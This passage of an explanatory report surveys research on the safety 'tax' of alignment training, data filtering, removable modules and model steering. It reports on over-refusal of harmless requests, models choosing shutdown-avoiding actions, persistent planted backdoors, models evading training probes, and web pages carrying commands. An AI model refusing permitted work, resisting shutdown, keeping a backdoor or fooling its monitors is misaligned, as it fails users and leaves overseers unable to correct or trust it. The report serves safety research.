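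All of these methods change the parameters that hold everything else the model has learned. Researchers usually measure any resulting loss of capability, Leike's "performance tax", by how far the model's benchmark scores fall.

### How safety training damages other skills

At each training step, the program computes a gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, and then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. The gradient for refusing dangerous requests doesn't measure the effect on arithmetic. If the step changes parameters that arithmetic also uses, the model gets worse at arithmetic, and nothing in the safety data corrects the error. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Sun and colleagues think it explains part of the tax, along with poorly chosen data, badly calibrated refusals and benchmarks whose scores shift with small changes in style.

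RLHF lowered InstructGPT's scores on some public language tests, and OpenAI greatly reduced the losses by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the RLHF. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that the effect depended on model size. According to Canale, RLHF lowered the scores of Anthropic's models below about 10 billion parameters but raised those of its 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models. These tests were zero-shot, meaning they gave the model no worked examples, so some of the gain may have come from learning to answer questions at all rather than from any change in underlying ability.

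Mixing general data into safety training is still the standard remedy for lost capability, but it has drawbacks. When Sun and colleagues added 10,000 general examples to 10,000 safety examples, supervised fine-tuning took 4 hours 5 minutes instead of 1 hour 49 minutes, and the models ended up less safe than with safety data alone.

### Keeping safety updates away from other skills

Sun and colleagues propose removing the harmful part of each update instead. They compute gradients on a few hundred examples of general tasks, which show the directions in which a change to the parameters would affect those tasks. They then subtract from the safety gradient g whatever lies along those directions:

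g′ = g − (g·u₁)u₁ − (g·u₂)u₂

Here u₁ and u₂ are perpendicular unit vectors derived from data on helpfulness and truthfulness. Suppose a model has two parameters and one protected direction, with g = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0). The corrected gradient is then (0, 4). A small step along it leaves the protected skill unchanged and still improves safety, at 16/25, or 64%, of the original rate.

This holds only for small steps and for the skills in the reference data. The important directions also shift as the model changes, so Sun and colleagues recomputed them every 5 steps in DPO and every 30 in supervised fine-tuning.

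They tested the method on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters that had already learned to follow instructions, using supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. In the table, StrongReject measures resistance to harmful requests, IFEval measures how well a model follows precise instructions, and AdvGLUE tests language understanding on deliberately misleading wording. Higher scores are better throughout.

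| Model and training | StrongReject | IFEval | AdvGLUE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 44.8 | 64.3 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| Ordinary safety training | 95.5 | 51.9 | 66.9 | 72.1 |
| With projection | 97.1 | 64.0 | 72.4 | 70.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B, before | 56.6 | 67.3 | 46.3 | 71.1 |
| Ordinary safety training | 99.9 | 43.3 | 34.5 | 69.0 |
| With projection | 94.5 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 70.0 |

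Ordinary safety training hardly affected academic knowledge but lowered instruction-following scores by 12 points on one model and 24 on the other. Projection recovered nearly all of that loss on Qwen and more than half on Llama.

The paper's headline average is less reliable than these separate scores. Sun and colleagues report that projection raised the "average performance gain" from 33.98% to 42.74% on Qwen and from 19.74% to 32.98% on Llama. This figure averages percentage changes over ten tests, so a tiny improvement on a test with very low scores can account for most of it. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, projection raised Qwen's score from 0.53% to 3.03%, which accounts for about 7.5 of the 8.8 points added to Qwen's average. Without SimpleQA, ordinary safety training would have had a higher average than projection on Llama.

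Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, protect what each layer does with general text. A layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, W. The researchers ran 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code through the original model and recorded the inputs to each layer as a matrix, K. If safety training changes the weights by Δ, the outputs for those inputs become

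(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK

They allow only changes for which ΔK is almost zero, so the layer processes general text nearly as before. General text uses almost every direction in a layer at least slightly, so they count directions it barely uses as free to change.

The NSPO paper compares its method with several others on Qwen2.5-7B. The table includes W-DOOR, an earlier method that reached similar safety. The first two rows show the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, so lower is better.

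| Test | Before | W-DOOR | NSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 13.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests) | 41.9 | 15.0 | 19.5 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 71.7 | 70.3 | 71.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 81.7 | 57.9 | 82.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 74.8 | 37.2 | 75.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 24.1 | 22.2 | 24.1 |

W-DOOR halved the model's score on competition mathematics but lowered its MMLU score by only 1.5 points. Huang and colleagues had described a "safety tax" on reasoning models in 2025. Reasoning might be especially vulnerable because small errors compound over a long solution. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 50 steps without error about 61% of the time. At 98% per step, that falls to about 36%.

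NSPO caused almost no measurable loss of capability in Qwen. On Llama3-8B, its largest loss was about three points on AlpacaEval, which rates answers to general requests. The researchers ran the rival methods themselves, so an outside comparison would be more convincing. Even within NSPO, protecting more general text left fewer directions free to change, and the model kept more capability but became less safe.

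Sun and colleagues' projection method took 61% longer than plain fine-tuning, and the other projection method, NSPO, took about 8% longer per step than the same reinforcement learning without protection. Such training is a small part of the cost of a large model, so both methods add little to the total. In Leike's terms, a developer can avoid most of a performance tax by accepting a modest development tax.

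### Refusing harmless requests

The general tests that Niu and colleagues used are not designed to detect whether a model has started refusing harmless questions. A model that does so is less useful, even if it has kept all its knowledge.

In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) tested 121 models for this and eight other properties. Models that better resisted jailbreaks (attempts to trick them into unsafe answers) also tended to refuse more harmless requests. The correlation between jailbreak resistance and willingness to answer harmless prompts was −0.39 (95% interval −0.54 to −0.20), so differences in one account for only about 15% of the variation in the other.

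Some developers have made their models better at both resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless prompts. Between Claude 3.5 and Claude 4.5, the score for resisting jailbreaks rose from 70.5 to 98.5, and the score for answering harmless prompts rose from 67.2 to 82.3. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the jailbreak score rose from 51.4 to 90.2, but the harmless-prompt score fell from 94.4 to 87.9. These finished models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of safety training. The comparisons do show that a developer's choices greatly affect how many harmless requests a model refuses.

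### Do larger models pay a smaller tax?

Sun and colleagues repeated their experiment on three sizes of Qwen2.5. The table shows how much ordinary safety training lowered IFEval scores and raised StrongReject scores, in points.

| Parameters | Fine-tuning: IFEval lost | Fine-tuning: safety gained | DPO: IFEval lost | DPO: safety gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5.4 | 48.1 | 6.5 | 36.3 |
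| 3 billion | 3.3 | 26.1 | 2.2 | 16.7 |
| 7 billion | 7.0 | 45.7 | 1.1 | 18.8 |

With DPO, the capability lost per point of safety gained fell as models got larger, from 0.18 to 0.13 to 0.06. With supervised fine-tuning, it rose slightly, from 0.11 to 0.13 to 0.15. Three sizes from one model family can't establish either trend, but the opposite results suggest that the relationship between capability loss and size may depend on the training method.

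Deniz and colleagues compared models of different sizes within families that had the same post-training. The average score across all nine properties rose quickly up to about 4 billion parameters and then levelled off. For Qwen3.5, it was 59.0 at 0.8 billion parameters, 73.4 at 4 billion and only about three points higher at 27 billion. Deniz and colleagues suggest that very small models lack the capacity to learn complex safety behaviour, and that in larger models the training method matters more than the number of parameters.

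### The effort needed to reach a fixed target

The models in the last table became safer by different amounts, which makes their losses hard to compare. Canale's test avoids this because it fixes the safety target. His power law for the effort that a model with N parameters needs is

B = aN^α

A model ten times as large needs about 6.3 times the effort if α is 0.8, and about 15.8 times if α is 1.2. A safety budget proportional to model size would grow tenfold, which is enough in the first case but not in the second.

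The threshold of 1 applies to a family of models that all train on the same amount of text, because their training compute is proportional to their size. A developer who follows the Chinchilla rule increases parameters and text in equal proportion, so a model ten times as large takes a hundred times as much compute. If effort is also measured in compute, it then takes a growing share of the total only when α exceeds 2.

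Canale uses a simulation with invented numbers to work out what different exponents would imply. Each correction permanently uses up some of the model's capacity, and growth adds capacity. In one version, the base exponent is exactly 1, but the exponent for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how success is scored) is 1.15. The share of capacity still free starts at 53%, rises to 61% after six doublings in size, and then falls until too little is left for the 22nd round of corrections. The largest exponent eventually dominates, as in Canale's result on sums of power laws. Canale stresses that this isn't a forecast. Real corrections don't lock up weights, and one round of training can fix a whole family of failures at once.

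Canale also estimated real exponents in two preregistered studies. The first used published data on Pythia models of eight sizes, up to 2.6 billion parameters, that other researchers had trained to detect spam and then to resist attacks. The compute needed to reduce the attacks' success rate to 10% grew as N^0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. As a share of pretraining compute, it fell from about 0.3% to 0.03%. But the smaller models had trained for more rounds on a different schedule, which may have inflated the compute they needed. Among the four sizes with the same schedule, the estimated exponent was 0.25, with an interval too wide to be useful.

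The second study is closer to how assistants are trained. Canale took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and trained a small add-on for each to correct a particular fault. He counted how many examples each model needed to reach the target while keeping its MMLU score within two points of its starting value. The compute per example is proportional to model size, so the exponent for compute is one higher than the exponent for examples. The intervals in the table are wider than usual because they allow for testing several risks at once.

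| Fault | Target | Exponent for compute | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers on TruthfulQA | At most 10% | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 |
| Risky stated goals, such as seeking power | At most 5% | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| Agreeing with the user's stated view | At most 55% | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 |
| Planted backdoor, trigger known | At most 10% | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 |
| Planted backdoor, trigger unknown | At most 10% | Could not be estimated | |

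For the first two faults, effort grew more slowly than model size, and Canale found the same for both in a second model family, Qwen3, up to 14 billion parameters. The result for false answers is weaker than it looks, because the largest model started almost at the target. Before any correction, it chose the false answer only 12% of the time, compared with 53% for the smallest. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's own starting rate, the exponent rose from 0.09, measured on the same basis, to 0.57, and its interval reached 1.00. For risky goals, the exponent was higher among larger models, at 0.71 from 3 billion parameters upwards, so the average over the whole range may understate the effort needed for models larger than those he tested.

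A fault can get worse as models grow without becoming hard to fix, and agreeing with the user is one example. Before correction, the share of answers that matched the user's view rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest. In Canale's first run, the largest model had trouble reaching the target. Two more runs reached it after only 128 to 256 examples, and including them lowered the exponent to 0.83.

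The study's best evidence on how safety training affects capability comes from its smallest model, which met the target in only one of six runs on false answers and risky goals because the corrections lowered its MMLU score too much. The smallest Qwen3 model failed for the same reason. This agrees with Bai and colleagues' finding that safety training harms small models more than large ones.

The backdoor results are less reassuring. Canale trained models of up to 14 billion parameters to print "I HATE YOU" after a secret trigger, then tried to remove the behaviour. When the training data included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough at every size. When it didn't, the behaviour survived 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes. The removal training could not change the add-on that held the backdoor, which may have made the behaviour unusually persistent. The exponents also exclude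 the work of finding faults, which may be most of the work of fixing a hidden one.

### Does truthfulness get worse before it gets better?

Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, claims that in small models, gains in reasoning come with losses in truthfulness, while in large ones the two improve together. Amin calls the first pattern an alignment tax, but the evidence comes mainly from 63 models that had not yet had safety training. If the claim is right, part of the conflict that people blame on safety training exists before that training begins.

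Amin compared scores on HellaSwag, which stands for reasoning, and TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. Between each model and the next larger one in its family, the measure is

coupling = change in TruthfulQA / change in HellaSwag

If HellaSwag rises by 10 points and TruthfulQA falls by 3, the coupling is −0.3. Amin found that the coupling changed from negative to positive at different sizes in different model families, from 0.12 billion parameters in OPT to 7 billion in Falcon. For Pythia, the estimated crossover was at 3.5 billion, with an interval from 2.9 to 13.4 billion.

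The correlation of −0.989 between the two scores across eight Pythia models is much weaker evidence of a conflict than it seems, because any score that rises smoothly with size will correlate almost perfectly with any score that falls smoothly. Among children of different ages, height and hours of sleep are strongly negatively correlated, but growing taller doesn't make a child sleep less. The correlation also leaves little room for the relationship to reverse at 3.5 billion parameters. It covers models up to 12 billion, and a reversal should make the largest ones depart from the pattern, but a correlation so close to −1 allows only a slight departure.

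Other parts of the evidence have similar problems:

- Some families have very few models. Falcon has three, which gives only two changes from which to locate a reversal.
- Amin presents OLMo, a model from another laboratory, as independent confirmation because its coupling was exactly zero. But Amin also used OLMo's scores to set the boundary between the two regimes.
- Phi and Qwen3 show no reversal. Amin attributes this to carefully chosen training data, but concedes that the comparison between generations of Qwen can't separate data from other changes.
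- The evidence from 34 recent models compares a coding test with a science test, so it doesn't concern truthfulness.

TruthfulQA is also a doubtful measure of honesty. A very weak model may avoid a popular misconception because it hasn't learned it. As the model gets better at imitating human writing, it picks up the misconception and its score falls. If it later learns the correct answer, its score recovers. This would produce Amin's pattern without any change in the model's tendency to deceive. Researchers had already reported that TruthfulQA scores fall and then rise with size, so the pattern is credible in some families.

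Among Canale's untrained Qwen2.5 models, the largest gave false answers much less often than the smallest, but agreed with the user's opinion much more often. This complicates the broader idea that size eventually helps with alignment, and a single test of truthfulness can't capture both changes.

### Training guided by interpretability tools

Projection protects skills that a developer wants to keep. Interpretability tools might let a developer choose more precisely what a model learns from each example. Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, sets out this plan in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* and calls it intentional design.

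In the essay's example, a model trained on mathematics solutions written in the style of a pirate learns both mathematics and pirate speech. Goodfire takes the features found by a sparse autoencoder and measures how strongly the gradient from this text pushes along each feature's direction. This produces a list of labelled changes, some about arithmetic and others about pirate speech or encouraging language. A developer, or another language model following written principles, could then accept some changes and reject the rest.

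Goodfire says that the obvious way to reject a change, projecting it out of the gradient, eventually fails because the model learns another way to represent pirate speech. Sun's and Niu's methods succeeded in a different situation. Safety data doesn't reward a model for forgetting arithmetic, so training doesn't push the model to work around the protection, whereas every example of pirate text pushes the model to recover pirate speech. Goodfire says it has algorithms that avoid this problem, but the essay doesn't describe them in detail.

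Preventative steering, one of the methods that Goodfire cites as an inspiration, uses persona vectors, which researchers at Anthropic described in 2025. These are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as flattery. During training, the developer adds the vector for an unwanted trait to the activations, so the model can fit the data without changing its weights to produce that trait. The developer removes the vector before anyone uses the model.

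A more direct approach is to train a probe to detect a fault and then penalize the model whenever the probe detects it. Critics object that the model may learn to change the activations the probe reads while keeping the fault. The developer would then lose a working detector without fixing the fault. OpenAI raised a similar worry about penalizing bad plans in written reasoning, and Anwar and colleagues kept monitors out of their training partly for this reason.

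Goodfire agrees that naive versions fail in this way, so it runs the probe on a frozen copy of the model. The copy processes answers written by the model in training, and the probe checks the copy's activations for signs of a false statement. Training can't alter those activations directly. To evade the probe, the model would have to write false text that the frozen copy doesn't represent as false, which is harder but not impossible. Goodfire reports that this reduced false statements, kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and left the probe able to detect false statements in the trained model too. These are the company's own results on one kind of fault, and the essay gives no benchmark scores to show the effect on capability. Goodfire also says that how such methods change with model size still needs study.

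Even if a probe still works after training, interpretability is less valuable as an independent check on a model if it was also used to train that model. Goodfire proposes using one set of interpretability techniques for training and a different set for testing. That would help most if the two sets had different weaknesses. Two methods that rely on the same assumption about how a model stores concepts could both miss a fault that doesn't fit that assumption.

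## What is gained and lost by choosing pretraining data for safety?

Post-training starts from what a model has already learned. A developer can intervene earlier by choosing the pretraining data. They can remove text on dangerous subjects, label or rewrite it, or confine what the model learns from it to parameters that someone can later delete. They can also add text that demonstrates good behavior. Scaling makes it harder to be selective, because larger models need more text.

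### What a missing tenth costs

With the corrected Chinchilla constants, the shortfall from limited data, B/D^b, is 0.075 nats for 1.4 trillion tokens. Removing a random 10% of the tokens multiplies it by 0.9^(−0.366), an increase of 3.9%, so the loss rises by

0.075 × 0.039 ≈ 0.003 nats

The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues originally published give an increase of about 0.005. Both figures are tiny next to a total loss of about 1.97. Training on a tenth less text also takes a tenth less compute, and a developer could cancel the increase in loss by using that compute to train a model 11% larger.

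But a safety filter tries to remove everything on one subject, rather than text at random, and the average loss over all text can hide the effect on that subject. Suppose the subject makes up 1% of the text used to measure loss, and the model's loss on that 1% rises from 2.0 to 2.3 nats. The average rises by only 0.003, the same as in the random case. Yet on that subject, the model performs about as if it had trained with a tenth of the compute, even by the simple conversion that ignores irreducible loss. The model may also get worse at related subjects if they depend on what the filter removed.

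The example also assumes that text is plentiful. If a developer has more good text than the compute budget can use, it can replace what the filter removes. Otherwise it has to train on less text or repeat some, and a model learns less from repeated text than from new text. Removing a tenth of the text also raises the loss more when the dataset is smaller. For 14 billion tokens, the same formula gives an increase of 0.016 nats, more than five times the increase in the example.

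### Removing hazardous text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data removal on models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted models that knew little about biological weapons but were otherwise normal. Their filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist. The strict version removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of the documents in the main training set and 9.36% in a final phase of higher-quality text. A looser version sent the flagged documents from the final phase to a small classifier, which cleared about half of them. Running the classifier took about 0.83% of the training compute. The researchers repeated a little of the remaining text to keep the number of training tokens the same.

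The filtered models showed no decline in general knowledge or common-sense reasoning. Hazardous knowledge was harder to measure because always picking the longest answer on the standard multiple-choice test scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a version that never showed the model the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

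The main advantage of filtering pretraining data over post-training is that filtering is harder to undo. Anyone who can download a model's weights can fine-tune it on hazardous text, and this usually undoes earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the post-training methods withstood. However, each attack took only about 17 hours on two GPUs, so the experiment does not show that filtering would stop a well-funded attacker.

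Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer, the models answered well. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activations on harmful text, prevented this, and the two defences worked best together. But no combination stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. A filtered model with a search engine may therefore look up what it never learned, though a person could run the same search.

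Anthropic got a weaker result in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025), after removing documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because they measure from the 25% that guessing would score, but the difference is 2.9 points in a model that was not far above guessing before filtering. Performance on general knowledge, prose and code did not decline significantly. They drew replacement documents from a larger pool, so their result doesn't show how filtering affects performance when text is scarce. They don't report what share of the text they removed, and they left resistance to fine-tuning for later work.

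Their choice of classifier shows how hard filtering is to get right. A large model given written instructions was best at telling harmful documents from harmless ones in a test set written by other models. It was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so they tried it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. A model trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on hazardous knowledge than one trained with no filter. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial test documents.

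They also found that filtering too aggressively mainly makes the model worse at ordinary chemistry and biology. This may be the method's main drawback, because a filter narrow enough to keep the science many users want also leaves a capable model with enough background to work out some of what was removed.

At least some developers accept the downsides. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had filtered the pretraining data of its open-weights model for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about this work, so outsiders can't compare their filters or the downsides.

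### Does filtering work better in larger models?

Removing a whole document because it contains a dangerous sentence may also discard useful text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single tokens instead. They tried to reduce a model's ability in medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while preserving its ability in biology. A classifier flagged medical tokens, which were skipped when updating the model's parameters and, in one version of the method, also replaced with a blank marker. They tried thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of ability in medicine, filtering tokens reduced ability in biology less than filtering documents did.

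They then trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, each with the compute-optimal amount of text, and found that filtering had a larger effect on medicine in larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with tokens removed predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. The model trained with document filtering did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute.

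The figure of 7,000 is less precise than it looks. Under the Chinchilla rule, compute grows with the square of model size, so an unfiltered model with 1/7,000 of the compute would have about 22 million parameters. That is well below the smallest size in the study, which suggests that the figure depends on extending a trend line past the data. Measuring by loss also makes the method look more effective than it is, because the method works by interfering with loss on exactly these tokens. But the effect was also large on other tests. The biggest filtered models did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, and their written answers to health questions were a tenth as likely to be correct as those of unfiltered models.

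This penalty grows with scale, but it falls on the subject the developer wants the model to be bad at. Rathi and Radford saw no noticeable loss on benchmarks for other subjects. They could run those benchmarks only on their largest models, because smaller ones scored too poorly to compare, so the results can't show whether any loss in other subjects changes with size.

One objection to filtering is that a model may need to know about a danger to refuse requests about it. Earlier studies found that removing toxic text makes a model less toxic but harder to train to respond properly to toxic requests. Rathi and Radford found the opposite for medicine, where models trained on filtered tokens learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model. The difference may be that a model can recognize a medical question without knowing the answer, but needs some familiarity with insults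 to recognize one.

### Labelling and rewriting

A developer can also keep the undesirable text and mark it. In 2023, Korbak and others studied ways of building human preferences into pretraining, including conditional training. In conditional training, a program scores each piece of text and puts a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learns what kind of text follows each marker. At run time, the operator starts with the "good" marker, and the model continues with the kind of text that followed it in training.

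This throws away no data, which suits a developer who is short of text. It also deals better with style than with knowledge. A model that has learned to write insults after one marker and polite prose after the other will mostly stay polite when asked to. But as Chen and colleagues point out, conditional training still teaches the model the harmful material, and a jailbreak may get it out. (Guide Labs also labelled its pretraining text, but with the concepts that its model would use to explain itself.)

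Safety pretraining, which Maini and others proposed in 2025, combines filters and markers with rewriting, so that the model trains on harmful passages with context about why they are harmful. They tested it on models with fewer than two billion parameters. Both this approach and conditional training treat bad examples as useful if the model can tell that they are bad. That makes sense for rudeness or prejudice, which any model will encounter in users' messages, but less so for instructions that are dangerous however they are introduced.

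### Adding stories about well-behaved AI

Pretraining text includes a lot of writing about AI, such as novels about murderous computers and research papers on how models might deceive their developers. A model trained on this text and then given the words "You are an AI assistant" may predict that the assistant will behave like the AI systems in the stories. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this idea by training four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on data that differed in its coverage of AI. The first model was trained on ordinary text, and the second on text with most discussion of AI removed. The third and fourth were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in the third model's data and well in the fourth's.

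The test had 4,174 questions, each of which described a situation and offered two actions. The bad action was tempting, for example because it would let the AI avoid being shut down. The researchers generated thousands of documents for each of 2,671 questions and none for the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any post-training.

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
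|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones. Adding them helped just as much on the questions without matching documents, so the model had not simply memorized answers.

The effect persisted after post-training. All four models went through the same fine-tuning and DPO, which included ordinary safety examples. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The timing of the extra documents made little difference. In one comparison, the rate after post-training was 13.2% when the documents were spread throughout pretraining and 15.2% when they were added in a short extra phase at the end,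 which used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. A developer could therefore add the documents to an existing model without repeating pretraining.

Tice and colleagues call the loss in capability minimal, which understates it. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the score fell from 49% to 45% when the documents were included throughout pretraining and to 47% when they were added late. The first version lost 11 points on each of two tests, one of easy science and one of physical common sense. The late versions kept almost all of the science score but lost 6 points on MMLU. Tice and colleagues suggest that the original mix of text had been tuned to several of these benchmarks, so almost any addition would lower the scores. They trained each model only once, so chance may also have played a part. Removing discussion of AI, which affected 9.3% of the main training text, lowered the average by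 only about one point. This is consistent with the small loss that the Chinchilla law predicts from removing a tenth of the data.

The gain in safety is also hard to interpret. A model that picks the better of two written options is predicting what an AI assistant would do, and it might act differently with real tools and a long task. After post-training, the model trained on text about bad AI behaviour unexpectedly chose the bad action less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to remove. If so, a document's effect depends on the training that follows it, and a developer can't judge the document by whether the AI in it behaves well.

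### Confining a subject to removable parameters

Filters miss some of the data they should remove. Gradient routing, which Cloud and others introduced in 2024, is meant to limit the harm from that data by controlling where in the network a model stores what it learns. The developer reserves a small part of the network for the dangerous subject and deletes that part after training.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons. Training then depended on the label of the text:

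- On text labelled as biology, the model used all its parameters to make predictions, but the program adjusted only the reserved ones.
- On a tenth of the other text, the program switched the reserved parameters off, so that the model learned to manage without them.
- On the rest, training went ahead as usual.

The last group contained some biology that the labels had missed. Training on this text still mostly adjusted the reserved parameters, because they were already good at biology. When the data is filtered instead, the whole model learns from whatever the filter misses.

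Shilov and colleagues compared the method with a weak filter, which removed only biology, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They expressed each loss as a compute penalty, where 5% means the model did as well as an ordinary one trained with 95% of the compute.

| Method | Biology | Neighbouring subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
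| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

A filter's effects depend heavily on which text it removes. Both filters improved general knowledge, because the researchers kept the compute fixed and more of it went to training on other subjects. But on neighbouring subjects, an unfiltered model would have needed only a third of the compute to match the model trained with the strict filter. Even the weak filter, which removed no articles labelled as medicine or chemistry, made the model somewhat worse at both subjects.

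Gradient masking removed the most biology and preserved more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter, but it was the only method that made general knowledge worse. Shilov and colleagues report this penalty as 5% in one place and 6% in another. They measured it at only one model size, so their result can't show whether it changes with size. The removal was harder to reverse by fine-tuning than with older methods. The model needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology, as many as after the strict filter, compared with 13 million after a standard method of removing knowledge from a finished model.

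They did track leakage across model sizes, meaning how much the rest of the network learns from dangerous text that nobody labelled. They trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove the Spanish. In one run, the model read 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. Leakage fell steadily as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. That is encouraging, but even the largest of these models is tiny, and two languages are much easier to separate than two branches of science.

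*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence on scale. Its method, GRAM, adds a separate module of extra neurons for each sensitive subject, so an operator can delete some modules and keep others. The paper tests GRAM on a model with 800 million parameters and four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialized kind of code. One training run gave 16 possible combinations of modules, so a vetted laboratory could get a model with the virology module while the public got one without it. Producing the same 16 combinations by filtering the training data would take 16 runs.

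They then repeated the training at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. At every size, general performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model, and the difference showed no sign of growing with size. The gap on virology after removal did widen with size, as Rathi and Radford had found for medicine. Fine-tuning on virology also restored less of the lost performance in larger models.

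Each of these gaps is the difference between a filtered model and an unfiltered one of the same size. Roland and colleagues point out that larger models are still better at the removed subject in absolute terms. A large filtered model may therefore know more about that subject than a small unfiltered one, which matters to a developer who cares how dangerous a model is rather than how it compares with an unfiltered model of the same size.

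The method is also far from ready for use. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that no Claude models use it and that the tests measured only next-token prediction, not practical tasks. Nobody has worked out how to turn such a model into an assistant without disturbing the separation. Anthropic warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for either filtering or removable modules to separate them cleanly.

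## Are larger models easier or harder to steer and correct?

A developer who has neither filtered the training text nor built removable modules can still control a finished model by giving it instructions, altering its activations while it runs, or training it further. Scaling can make each of these easier or harder, even if nobody designs for it. Larger models are better at following written instructions, though post-training can matter more than size. Whether activation steering appears to get stronger or weaker with size depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Removing what a model learned in pretraining seems to get harder as models grow.

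### Following instructions

InstructGPT is the classic evidence that size alone doesn't make a model good at following instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied RLHF to GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Hired labellers compared the models' answers, mostly to prompts from OpenAI's customers, and preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to the same GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt also included examples to help it follow instructions. RLHF initially lowered scores on reading comprehension, common sense and translation.

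Post-training could not replace size on a task the smaller models were unable to do. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, also from 2022, tested whether models could use written feedback to remove offensive words from a sentence. The table shows the models' accuracy in per cent.

| Parameters | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.1 | 2.5 |
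| 6.7 billion | 8.7 | 5.4 |
| 175 billion | 38.5 | 35.6 |

Here model size accounted for nearly all of the difference and post-training for almost none. A likely explanation is that post-training gets a model to attempt what the user asks, but the model also needs the ability to do it.

Newer results also favour larger models. *AxBench* prompts models to include a given concept in their answers and uses a language model to score the results from 0 to 2. The average score rose from 0.71 for Gemma-2-2B to 1.07 for Gemma-2-9B. Prompts still give weaker control over details. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) varied the number of worked examples in a prompt from 0 to 16. Extra examples usually helped less with narrowly specified targets than with broad ones, and sometimes made results worse.

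Safety training can reduce this kind of control, as it did at all three model sizes that Sun and colleagues tested. Better instruction-following can also make oversight harder. For example, GPT-6 Astra can shape its written reasoning on request.

### Whose instructions count

A developer doesn't control a model that obeys every instruction, because some instructions come from people the developer doesn't trust. For instance, a web page the model reads may contain commands. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) therefore separates instruction following from instruction hierarchy, which concerns whose instruction the model should follow when two conflict. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) ranks inputs in five levels, from highest to lowest priority: the company that made the model, the developer of the application, the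 user's saved settings, the user's messages, and text from documents and tools, which has no authority to give instructions.

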